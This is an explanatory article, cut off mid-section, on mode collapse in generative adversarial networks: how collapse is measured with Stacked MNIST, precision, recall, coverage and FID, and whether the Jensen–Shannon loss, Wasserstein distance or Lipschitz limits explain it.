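# Mode collapse in generative adversarial networks: causes, lost tails and frequency

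## What mode collapse is and how it is measured

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learns from a set of real examples, most often images, how to produce new ones like them. Mode collapse is a training failure in which the output has much less variety than the data. For example, a GAN trained on all ten handwritten digits might draw only ones, and one trained on photographs of dogs might produce the same dog from several angles. The failure is easy to miss because each sample may look excellent on its own, and it has also proved hard to measure.

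In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution. GAN researchers use the word more loosely, for any region where the data concentrate, such as a digit class, a breed of dog or a cluster of points on a plane.

### The game and its ideal ending

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the training as a game between two networks. The generator $G$ takes a vector $z$ of random noise from a simple "latent" distribution, usually Gaussian or uniform, and turns it into a synthetic sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample, real or synthetic, and outputs the probability that it came from the data. Both networks train on one quantity, the value function, which adjustments to $D$ push up and adjustments to $G$ push down:

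$$\min_G\max_D V(D,G),\qquad V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{real }x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{noise }z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over real samples in the first term and over noise vectors in the second.

The first term is high when $D$ gives real samples a probability near 1, and the second is high when $D$ gives synthetic samples a probability near 0. Only the second term contains $G$, so the data affect the generator only through the discriminator's scores. In practice, training alternates between one or a few gradient steps for $D$ and one for $G$. Goodfellow and colleagues also recommended training $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising the second term, because that term gives almost no gradient early in training, when the discriminator can reject crude samples with confidence.

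What would the best possible discriminator do? Hold the generator fixed, and write $p_{\text{data}}$ for the distribution of the data and $p_g$ for that of the generator's samples. At any point $x$ the discriminator's output contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to the value. An expression of the form $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ peaks at $y = a/(a+b)$, so the optimal discriminator is

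$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

With $D^*$ substituted in, the value function depends only on the generator and equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_g$ and $p_{\text{data}}$. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore reaches the minimum, $-\log 4$, only when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, and $D^*$ is then ½ everywhere. In theory, a generator that omits part of the data distribution always scores worse than one that matches it exactly.

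That result identifies where the best score lies. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches it, but under conditions no real GAN meets. Both networks need enough capacity to represent any function the proof requires, and the discriminator must reach its optimum after every change to the generator. The updates must change the distribution $p_g$ directly, in small steps, rather than the weights of a network. The expectations in the value function are taken over the true distribution, which amounts to having unlimited data. In the 2014 paper, they acknowledged that optimising $D$ fully at each step takes too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset, and that a real generator covers only a limited family of distributions, but they noted that neural networks tend to work well anyway.

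Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, cautioned that the proof relies on convexity, which is lost when the updates act on network weights. He wrote that there was, at that time, no theoretical argument that GAN games with deep networks should or should not converge. Much of the later dispute about the cause of mode collapse is over which of the proof's unmet conditions matters.

### Kinds of collapse

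"Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) warned of this problem, which it called "the Helvetica scenario". If the generator trains too long without updates to the discriminator, it maps too many values of $z$ to the same output. Goodfellow later defined mode collapse in nearly the same words. He described complete collapse, where every $z$ gives the same output, as rare and partial collapse as common. In partial collapse, the generated images may share a colour scheme or texture, or show different views of the same dog.

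A generator can also lose variety by missing whole modes, which is called mode dropping, or by reaching every mode but producing little variety within each, which is called intra-mode collapse. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, built a separate test for each. To test for intra-mode collapse, they coloured handwritten digits at random from a known distribution and compared the colours of the generated digits with it. The generated colours were less diverse than that distribution, and the researchers noted that the loss was almost invisible to anyone looking at the samples. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, argue that the field has concentrated on mode dropping and that intra-mode collapse can persist even when training looks stable.

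A generator can cover every mode of a distribution and still lose its tails, which are the rare extreme values. For example, data that follow a single bell curve have only one mode, which a generator can hardly miss. But if its outputs never fall more than two standard deviations from the mean, it has lost the outermost 5% or so of the data. Counting modes will not detect this loss, but it will show up in a tail ratio, which compares the shares of generated and real samples beyond some threshold.

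Mode collapse can be confused with memorisation and with "model collapse". Memorisation is when a generator reproduces its training examples, and if it memorised all of them, its output would have all their variety. Model collapse is the decay that occurs when developers train successive models on the synthetic output of earlier ones.

### Counting modes

Metz and colleagues give two reasons why looking at samples is a poor way to check for mode collapse. Viewers cannot notice missing modes when the data have more modes than the screen has samples. Dropping modes also tends to *improve* the samples, because the generator can devote its capacity to the most common and typical modes. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) connects the habit of judging by eye to older generative models. Developers fitted those models by maximum likelihood, which gives a model an infinite penalty if it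 assigns zero probability to any training example. This made dropping modes effectively impossible, so sample quality was a fair basis for comparison. It is not a fair basis for GANs, because better-looking samples may come from a better model or from one that has dropped modes.

Researchers turned to artificial data whose modes they could count. The simplest is a ring of eight Gaussian clusters on a plane, where a plot shows which clusters the generator covers. When Metz and colleagues tested a standard GAN on this ring, it never gave significant probability to more than one cluster at a time. Their modified version, which takes the discriminator's next few updates into account when it updates the generator, spread over all eight.

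Stacked MNIST is the harder and more widely used test. MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. To make one Stacked MNIST image, a researcher picks three digits at random and places them in the red, green and blue channels of a single 28 × 28 picture. Each channel can hold any of ten digits, so there are 1,000 equally likely combinations, and each combination is a mode. To score a generator, the researcher draws samples from it, runs a ready-made digit classifier on each channel, and counts the combinations that appear at least once. Metz and colleagues' version uses 25,600 samples, while *VEEGAN* (2017) and *PacGAN* (2017), which both propose remedies for collapse, use 26,000.

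Counting a combination as covered if it appears at least once is a lenient test. With 26,000 samples, a perfect generator produces each combination about 26 times, but a generator that produces some combination at a tenth of that rate still has about a 93% chance of producing it at least once. Papers therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the generated combinations from an even spread over all 1,000, which is zero for a perfectly even generator and grows as the output becomes less even.

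Two methods can reach the same number of modes and still differ greatly in divergence. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) collects results for eleven methods, from an early convolutional GAN with 99 modes and a divergence of 3.40 to the paper's own model with all 1,000 modes and a divergence of 0.029. Adversarial denoising score matching, in the same table, also reaches all 1,000, but its divergence is 1.49. If the logarithms are natural, an even spread over only about 225 modes would give the same divergence.

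These scores also depend heavily on network size, so a low score partly reflects the experimenter's choice of architecture. Metz and colleagues found that reasonably sized GANs covered all 1,000 modes without any remedy, so they shrank the networks until the scores differed between methods. The standard GAN then found 628 modes on average with a discriminator half the size of the generator, and about 31 with one a quarter of the size. The classifier has to give every channel one of ten labels, so even a smudge counts as a digit. The test does not measure variety within a class, so it cannot detect intra-mode collapse. And because the modes are equally common, it cannot show whether GANs lose rare ones first.

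Few real datasets come with a complete list of modes. Without one, researchers must either infer variety from the samples themselves, as the birthday paradox test does from duplicates, or compare two sets of samples directly.

### Precision and recall

Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, proposed to split the comparison into two numbers. Informally, precision is the share of generated samples that are realistic, and recall is the share of the real distribution that the generator can produce. Formally, let $P$ be the distribution of the data and $Q$ that of the generator. Then $Q$ has precision $\alpha$ at recall $\beta$ if there is a common component $\mu$ such that

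$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu_Q$$

Here $\nu_P$ is the part of the data that the generator misses, and $\nu_Q$ is the part of the generator's output that does not match the data. In general, many pairs $(\alpha,\beta)$ satisfy the definition, and they form a trade-off curve. The highest precision on the curve is the share of $Q$ within the support of $P$ (the set of outputs with non-zero probability under $P$). The highest recall is the share of $P$ within the support of $Q$.

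For example, suppose the data fall into ten equally common classes, and a generator omits one class but reproduces the other nine perfectly, in equal proportions. Let $\mu$ be the even mixture of those nine. The generator's distribution is exactly $\mu$, so precision is $\alpha = 1$. The data are nine tenths $\mu$ and one tenth the missing class, so recall is $\beta = 0.9$. Judging samples individually, by eye or by machine, will not reveal the missing class, because each sample is realistic.

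Even the ideal discriminator from the 2014 proof gives this generator only a weak signal. On the nine classes it still produces, the generator's density is 10/9 of the data's, so $D^*$ is 9/19, or about 0.47, compared with 0.50 for a perfect match. $D^*$ equals 1 on the missing class, but the generator produces no samples there for the discriminator to score.

If the missing class makes up 1% of the data instead of 10%, recall rises to 0.99, which most readers would take for a near-perfect score, and $D^*$ on the generated samples is 0.4975. Finding none of the class in 100 generated images is weak evidence that it is missing, since 100 real images would contain none of it about 37% of the time. Yet for anyone who cares about that class, the generator has failed completely. Overall recall weights each class by its frequency, so losing a rare class barely lowers it.

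Researchers cannot compute the supports directly because they have only samples. Instead, they convert each image into numerical features with a pre-trained classifier and make estimates from those features. Sajjadi and colleagues grouped real and generated images into 20 clusters and compared how many of each kind fell into each cluster. This distinguished two GANs that had both collapsed to the digit 1, one producing only upright 1s and the other also producing a few slanted 1s. The precision–recall curve showed slightly higher recall for the second GAN, although a digit classifier did not distinguish between the two.

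*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version now in standard use. They found that the clustering method broke down when a generator packed many samples into a small region, as a collapsed generator does. Their method draws a sphere around each generated sample, reaching to its third-nearest generated neighbour, and treats the union of the spheres as the generator's support. Recall is the fraction of real images that fall inside this support. Precision is the fraction of generated images that fall inside the support built the same way from real images. When they removed a face generator's variety by restricting its noise, recall fell to zero and precision stayed high, as they should.

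However, this kind of recall only records whether a point falls inside a sphere, so it ignores how much probability the generator puts in each region. Lin and colleagues trained GANs on points spread evenly around a circle. A GAN with a common stabilising penalty had a recall of 0.948, although its samples bunched on narrow arcs. Its coverage, the fraction of spheres around real samples that contain a generated sample, was only 0.372. When they added their own remedy, recall hardly changed and coverage rose to 0.841. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the same remedy raised coverage from 0.637 to 0.731 at equal recall, but the gain was negligible when training used data augmentation (0.780 against 0.784). Recall can therefore miss uneven sampling, but it is less clear how much this matters for well-trained image GANs.

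Recall can rise when modes are lost. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) removed modes step by step from a set of images and measured recall in the features from each of the twelve layers of a network for radiology scans. Recall rose in all twelve layers, while coverage fell steadily. Removing modes thinned out the set that stood in for the generator's output, so its images' nearest neighbours were further away. This made the spheres larger, and they took in more real images. A collapsed GAN that still supplies the full number of samples would tend to crowd them together, so this error need not appear in every test of a GAN.

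Coverage is better here but also has failures. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such metrics on fourteen simple checks with known answers, including dropping nine of ten modes and comparing data with a heavy tail, where extreme values are unusually common. Every metric failed many of the checks. They advise against trusting these numbers as absolute grades, and published values support this. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists precision and recall on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The GAN BigGAN-deep has a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28. The later StyleGAN-XL has 0.78 and 0.53, and DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many steps, has 0.83 and 0.57. The gap in recall between 0.28 and 0.57 is informative, but it would be rash to conclude from the 0.57 that the diffusion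 model cannot generate 43% of ImageNet.

### Fréchet inception distance

Most papers on image generation lead with a single number, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, a researcher passes real and generated images through Inception, a classifier for natural photographs, and records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in each set. FID is the distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances:

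$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better, and losing variety raises it. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared variants of one face generator, those with high recall had lower FIDs than those with high precision.

A single FID score is not enough to identify what went wrong. Sajjadi and colleagues took five classes of CIFAR-10 as the real data and compared them with sets containing a growing number of classes. The set missing one class and the set with one extra class had similar FIDs. They also found two GANs for handwritten digits that both had an FID of 49, though one produced crisp versions of only some digits and the other produced poor versions of all ten.

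FID also depends only on the mean and covariance of image features. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) exploited this by starting from random noise and adjusting 512 images until their feature mean and covariance matched those of ImageNet. The resulting images look like static, but their FID was 24.7, lower (better) than the 58.6 of a set of real ImageNet photographs. Ordinary GAN training does not push a generator toward such images, so the experiment shows that FID can fail this way, not that it usually does.

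FID can also miss collapse without any tampering, which is more worrying for the study of collapse. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that BigGAN's images of lemons and of broccoli had very low recall but quite good FIDs. Those classes vary little, so missing most of their variation raises FID only slightly. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) presents four cases in which a collapsed generator had a better FID within a single class than a diverse one. These cases were hand-picked, and the choice of features seems to be part of the cause. With features from CLIP, a network that learned from captioned images, the diverse generator had the better (lower) average over classes, 39.37 against 41.20.

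In the ten-class example, if a generator drops a class with share $w$ of the data and is otherwise perfect, the mean of its features shifts by $w$ times the distance between that class and the rest. FID squares this shift, so the means contribute a hundred times less to the score for a missing 1% class than for a missing 10% class at the same distance. Considerable noise in FID can make such a small contribution hard to detect. In Chen's tests, two sets of real CIFAR-10 images that differed only by chance had an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images each and 1.99 with 25,000. Comparing models at the same sample size removes most of the resulting bias, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that FID changed by up to 14% in either direction between consecutive iterations of a single training run.

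## The view that the loss function is at fault

When the discriminator is optimal, the original GAN loss equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions, up to constants. One explanation of mode collapse is that this is the wrong quantity to minimise, and that a GAN trained on a better measure of the difference between the distributions would keep its modes. The case for this view comes mainly from two papers of January 2017. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) analyses problems with the original loss, and *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) proposes a replacement.

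### Four ways to measure a missing mode

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is the average, over samples from $p$, of the logarithm of the ratio between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The forward version, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_g)$, averages over the data, so it is infinite if the generator gives zero probability to any part of the data. Maximum likelihood minimises this version. The reverse version, $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\|p_{\text{data}})$, averages over the generator's output. It is large when the generator produces unrealistic samples, but a region that the generator never reaches adds nothing to the average.

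The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a compromise between the two. It compares each distribution with their even mixture $m = (p_{\text{data}}+p_g)/2$ and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|m) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_g\|m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence can never exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, is the least average distance that probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

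For example, suppose half of the data are at 0 and half at 10, and the generator puts all its output at 0. The forward KL contains the term $\tfrac12\log(\tfrac12/0)$, which is infinite. The reverse KL is only $\log(1/\tfrac12) = \ln 2 = 0.693$. The mixture $m$ has three quarters of its mass at 0 and one quarter at 10, which gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.216 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Matching the data would require moving half of the generator's mass a distance of 10, so the Wasserstein distance is 5. The table compares this collapsed generator with two others.

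| Measure | Collapsed: all output at 0 | Slightly off: half at 0.1, half at 10.1 | Rare mode missing: all output at 0, only 1% of data at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Reverse KL | 0.693 | ∞ | 0.010 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.216 | 0.693 | 0.003 |
| Wasserstein | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Most people would call the generator in the middle column nearly perfect, yet its Jensen–Shannon divergence is the maximum possible and three times that of the collapsed generator. The Wasserstein distance sensibly ranks it above the collapsed generator, but gives rare modes no special protection. Losing 1% of the data increases the distance exactly as much as shifting every sample by 0.1.

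### Why the gradient vanishes

Arjovsky and Bottou noted that, in practice, the generator's updates got worse as the discriminator improved. In theory, a better discriminator should help the generator, because it brings the loss closer to the true Jensen–Shannon divergence.

They traced this to geometry. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into the 12,288 numbers of a 64 × 64 colour image can produce only a small fraction of possible images. They proved that, for standard networks, the outputs lie on a collection of surfaces with no more dimensions than the random input. There is good evidence that real images also concentrate near a low-dimensional surface. Two such surfaces barely overlap unless they align exactly. Two crossing sheets of paper, for instance, meet only along a line, which has no area.

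A discriminator can then separate the two surfaces perfectly, outputting 1 on one and 0 on the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum of $\ln 2$ however close the surfaces are. The discriminator is also flat around almost every sample, and the generator learns only from the discriminator's slope at those samples. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if a discriminator is within $\epsilon$ of this perfect one, in both value and slope, the gradient of the original generator loss is smaller than $M\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$. Here $M$ bounds how strongly the generator's output responds to changes in its weights.

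They tested the idea on DCGAN, then a standard convolutional GAN. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose samples were very good. After 4,000 steps, the gradient reaching the generator had shrunk by five orders of magnitude in what they called the best case.

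A perfect, flat discriminator may not require thin surfaces. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) shows that it follows more directly from training on a finite number of samples. Two finite sets of points drawn from continuous distributions almost never share a point, so some function separates them.

This account convincingly explains why a generator might stop learning, but it doesn't explain mode collapse. A generator that covered every mode imperfectly would stop learning in the same way.

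### The non-saturating loss

To explain lost modes, Arjovsky and Bottou turned to the loss that developers use in practice, in which the generator maximises $\log D(G(z))$. They proved that when the discriminator is optimal, the gradient of this "non-saturating" loss with respect to the generator's weights $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_z[-\log D^*(G(z))] = \nabla_\theta\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_g\|p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_g\|p_{\text{data}})\big]$$

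The left-hand side holds $D^*$ fixed while $\theta$ changes. The reverse KL term is high for unrealistic samples and low for missing modes. The Jensen–Shannon term is symmetric in the two distributions, so it should not change this imbalance. They argue that this explains why GANs produce good-looking samples but drop many modes.

The minus sign also looked like a fault to them, because on its own the Jensen–Shannon term would push the two distributions apart. But writing out the logarithms shows that the whole bracket equals $2\,\mathrm{KL}(m\|p_{\text{data}})$, which is never negative and is zero only when the generator matches the data. The bracket is about 0.26 for the collapsed generator in the table and about 0.003 for the generator that misses a 1% mode. So the loss favours covering every mode, but only weakly when the missing mode is rare.

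This argument does not apply where the gradient of the original loss vanishes. The formula assumes that both distributions have densities, and it is useful only where the reverse KL is finite. The gradient vanishes when the data and the output lie on thin surfaces that barely overlap, in which case they have no densities and the reverse KL is infinite.

Arjovsky and Bottou also showed that if the discriminator is perfect except for small random errors in its value and slope, the non-saturating updates have infinite variance and no consistent direction. This result treats the two errors as independent, which they conceded was too strong an assumption. In their DCGAN tests, though, the gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and updates made with them visibly damaged the samples. This is good evidence of instability but weaker evidence that the loss steers a generator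 toward few modes.

They proposed two remedies. The first adds noise to both the real and the generated samples, which spreads the two distributions until they overlap. The second uses a measure that does not need overlap.

### From the Wasserstein distance to WGAN

*Wasserstein GAN* makes the case for the new measure with two parallel lines. The data are spread evenly along a vertical segment, and the generator's output along an identical segment a distance $\theta$ to one side. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\ln 2$ for every $\theta$ except 0, where it drops to zero, so it gives no indication of which way to move. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as the segments approach each other. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that with standard networks and bounded data, such as images, this distance always changes continuously with the generator's weights and has a gradient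 almost everywhere. (For data with tails so heavy that they have no finite mean, the distance can be infinite.)

Formally, the distance is the cost of the cheapest transport plan:

$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_g) = \inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\big[\|x-y\|\big]$$

A plan $\gamma$ pairs each bit of mass in the data with a bit of mass in the generator's output. Searching over all plans is infeasible for images, so Arjovsky and colleagues used Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality to search over functions instead.

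Take any function $f$ whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs, so $f(x)-f(y)$ is never more than $\|x-y\|$. Then for every plan $\gamma$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_g}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[f(x)-f(y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\|x-y\|\big]$$

Each such function gives a lower bound on the cost of every plan. The theorem states that the best lower bound equals the cost of the cheapest plan:

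$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_g) = \sup_{\|f\|_L\le 1}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[f(x)]$$

In the two-point example, the function $f(x)=x$ averages 5 on the data and 0 on the collapsed generator's output. The difference of 5 equals the average distance moved when half the mass moves by 10, so neither the function nor the transport plan can be improved.

WGAN uses a neural network $f_w$ for this function, and trains the generator to reduce the distance that the network estimates:

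$$\min_G\max_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f_w(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[f_w(G(z))]$$

The formula has no logarithms, and researchers call the network a critic because it outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability. A critic with a Lipschitz constant of up to $K$ estimates $K$ times the distance, which is harmless. Without a limit on this constant, training could increase the objective forever by scaling up the scores.

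Arjovsky and colleagues imposed the limit by weight clipping. After each update, they reset any critic weight outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearest end of the range. This bounds how steep the critic can be, but they called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". A wide range makes the critic harder to train fully because the weights take a long time to reach their limits, while a narrow range can make gradients vanish in a network with many layers.

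Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping was often to blame when a WGAN produced poor samples or failed to converge. Clipping could leave part of the critic's capacity unused and make gradients explode or vanish, as *Learning GANs and Ensembles Using Discrepancy* (2019) summarises their findings. They replaced it with a gradient penalty, a term added to the critic's loss:

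$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\Big[\big(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} f_w(\hat{x})\|_2 - 1\big)^2\Big]$$

Each $\hat{x}$ is a random point on the straight line between a real sample and a generated one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is "one-centred" because it is zero only where the slope is exactly 1. The target is 1 because an ideal critic has that slope along the lines between points that the optimal transport plan pairs, as $f(x)=x$ does between 0 and 10. Training pairs the points at random instead, so the penalty is an approximation, and it controls the slope only near the points it samples. Even so, this version, called WGAN-GP, worked with almost no tuning on a wide range of networks, including some with 101 layers. However, WGAN training can circle the solution without converging.

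### What the WGAN experiments showed about collapse

Arjovsky and colleagues compared WGAN with a standard GAN that used the non-saturating loss, training both on 64 × 64 photographs of bedrooms from the LSUN dataset. They tested each method with three generators in turn, always with a convolutional critic or discriminator.

With the ordinary DCGAN generator, both the standard GAN and WGAN produced good samples. The researchers then removed batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network, and cut the number of parameters by more than a factor of ten. The standard GAN failed to learn, while WGAN still produced samples. With the last generator, a four-layer network with 512 units per layer and no convolutions, the standard GAN showed significant mode collapse. WGAN's samples were better than the standard GAN's, though worse than those it had produced with the DCGAN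 generator. Arjovsky and colleagues reported no evidence of mode collapse in any WGAN experiment.

These results are encouraging but limited. The evidence on collapse comes from inspecting sheets of generated images by eye, without counting modes, and the training data contained only bedrooms. WGAN training also sometimes became unstable at high learning rates or when the critic's optimiser used momentum, which carries over part of each previous update.

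Arjovsky and colleagues claimed more about collapse than their experiments showed, writing that training the critic to optimality makes it "impossible" to collapse modes. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) sets out their reasoning. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by putting all its output on the points with the highest score, so each generator step is a partial collapse toward those points. If the critic returns to its optimum after every step, the scores at those points should fall before the collapse gets far. Developers can train a Wasserstein critic this thoroughly, but not an ordinary discriminator, because its gradient vanishes.

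This argument concerns the training procedure as much as the loss, and it assumes an optimal critic. In the experiments, the critic took five steps for each generator step. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged that when the critic has finite capacity, it is hard to know how close the estimate is to the true distance.

The error can be large. A critic that could represent only straight lines, $f(x)=ax+b$, would compare only averages. If the generator in the two-point example put all its output at 5, this critic would estimate a distance of zero, because the data also average 5. The true distance is 5, as it is for a generator at any single point between 0 and 10. Real critics are far more flexible than a straight line, but the theorem applies to the best possible function, and training finds only the best that one network reaches in a few steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a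 textbook on the theory of deep learning, teaches the account of separated supports and vanishing gradients, but defines mode collapse as covering only a few modes while still fooling a *weak* discriminator.

### Goodfellow's case against blaming the divergence

Goodfellow argued in the 2016 tutorial, shortly before the WGAN paper appeared, that the choice of divergence does not explain mode collapse. One piece of evidence was that GANs still produced sharp samples and tended to cover only a few modes when trained with a generator loss that, given an optimal discriminator, corresponds to the forward KL.

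His other argument was that GANs often collapse to fewer modes than their networks could represent, which the reverse KL does not favour. It favours one mode over two only when the model cannot fit both, as when a single bell curve is fitted to two distant clusters. In the two-point example, splitting the generator's output evenly between 0 and 10 lowers the reverse KL from 0.693 to zero. Goodfellow concluded that collapse came from a defect in the training procedure.

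The argument from capacity is hard to rebut, because every measure in the table is lowest when the generator matches the data. The forward-KL experiments are weaker evidence than they seem, because they do not show what would happen under a true forward KL, the measure that kept older maximum-likelihood models from dropping modes. In a GAN, the generator's loss is still an average over generated samples, so it never includes the infinite penalty for a missing mode. With an optimal discriminator, the loss that Goodfellow derived is −0.25 for the collapsed generator in the example and −0.5 for a perfect one, a modest difference.

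The divergence could still affect the route that training takes. A generator can shift probability from 0 to 10 only by moving its samples across a gap that contains no data, where an ideal discriminator gives every sample a score of zero. *A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)* (2020) describes a similar case, in which the data form well-separated Gaussian clusters and the generator starts as a single Gaussian around 0. Training on a divergence will then probably miss the clusters far from 0.

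### The loss or the limit on the critic?

WGAN replaced the loss and also limited how steep the critic could be. Later work suggests that much of the benefit came from the limit. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) shows that when the discriminator is unrestricted, its gradient is often uninformative for the generator. WGAN avoids this problem, but a version of the Wasserstein loss with a relaxed Lipschitz condition can still have it.

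The two-point example shows why, once the points have some width. Let half of the data follow a bell curve around 0 and half a bell curve around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let the generator reproduce only the curve around 0. The ideal discriminator's score, expressed as log-odds (the number a network computes before converting it to a probability), is

$$s(x) = \log\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e^{10x-50}\right)$$

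At $x=0$, in the middle of the generator's samples, the slope of this function is about $2\times10^{-21}$. The slope stays close to zero until $x$ approaches 5 and then rises to 10, so the generator receives almost no signal that a second mode exists. The ideal Wasserstein critic for the same two distributions is $f(x)=x$, which has a slope of 1 at every sample and points toward the missing mode. Because the critic cannot change abruptly, a high score at $x=10$ also affects the scores near $x=0$.

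*On the Lipschitz Regularity of Optimal Discriminators* (ICLR 2026) proves that the optimal discriminator's Lipschitz constant grows without bound where the generator's support is negligible compared with that of the data. In the example, the steepest part of the curve has slope $10/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the curves, so the slope has no upper limit as the modes become narrower. The theorem uses non-parametric assumptions and holds regardless of architecture or training algorithm. The paper also gives a condition on the generator's support that keeps the constant bounded.

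*On the Lipschitz Regularity of Optimal Discriminators* presents this as an explanation of mode collapse, in which unbounded slopes make the generator's updates unstable. It also uses the result to explain why two methods help: gradient penalties and spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights to limit the network's steepness. The explanation seems incomplete as an account of how collapse begins, because the constant grows where the generator already has almost no mass, so part of the data must be missing first. The generator's updates also depend on slopes at its own samples, and few of those lie in the steep region. In the example, fewer than one in a million falls beyond 5. The theorem may better explain why a collapsed generator fails to recover.

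Pinto and Birmpa (2026), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling*, prove a related result for the KL divergence instead of the GAN loss. If two fixed distributions are finite sets of points with none in common, then as $L$ grows, the scores of the best critic with Lipschitz constant at most $L$ rise to infinity on one set and stay below a fixed bound on the other. They saw the same pattern in a numerical test with 200 points in four dimensions as they raised $L$ from 1 to 100,000.

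Their framework also connects the rival losses. The KL objective behaves like a rescaled Wasserstein distance when $L$ is small and approaches the ordinary KL divergence as $L$ grows. Pinto and Birmpa suggest starting training with a small $L$, while the real and generated samples are far apart, and increasing it later, but they did not train a generator to test this.

In *How does Lipschitz Regularization Influence GAN Training?*, Qin, Mitra and Wonka take a practical approach and make a stronger claim, arguing that a Lipschitz limit makes all loss functions work in effectively the same way. They report support for this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a dataset of faces. The claim is mathematically plausible because a tight limit confines the scores to a narrow range, where any smooth loss is nearly linear, and the WGAN loss is exactly linear. If they are right, comparing losses without holding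 the limit constant reveals little about the cause of collapse.

Limiting the discriminator's slope does not guarantee stable training either. *Smoothness and Stability in GANs* (2020) derives three conditions on the optimal discriminator that, if all are met, make the generator's loss smooth. The discriminator's slope must be bounded, must not change abruptly from one point to the next, and must not change abruptly when the generator changes. Common GAN losses do not satisfy all three. A Wasserstein critic has a bounded slope, but the slope can still jump. If the generator in the two-point example puts all its output at 5, the ideal critic between 0 and 10 is $|x-5|$, which has a corner where the samples are. A sample at 5.001 is pushed toward 10 and one at 4.999 toward 0, both as strongly as the slope limit allows.

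## The view that training circles instead of settling

Goodfellow concluded that mode collapse comes from the training procedure, not the loss. A GAN's two networks push the same quantity in opposite directions, and training should end at a saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, where neither the generator nor the discriminator can improve alone. In the most developed account of what goes wrong, gradient steps tend to circle that point, and the generator passes through the modes one after another instead of covering them all at once.

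### Which network moves first

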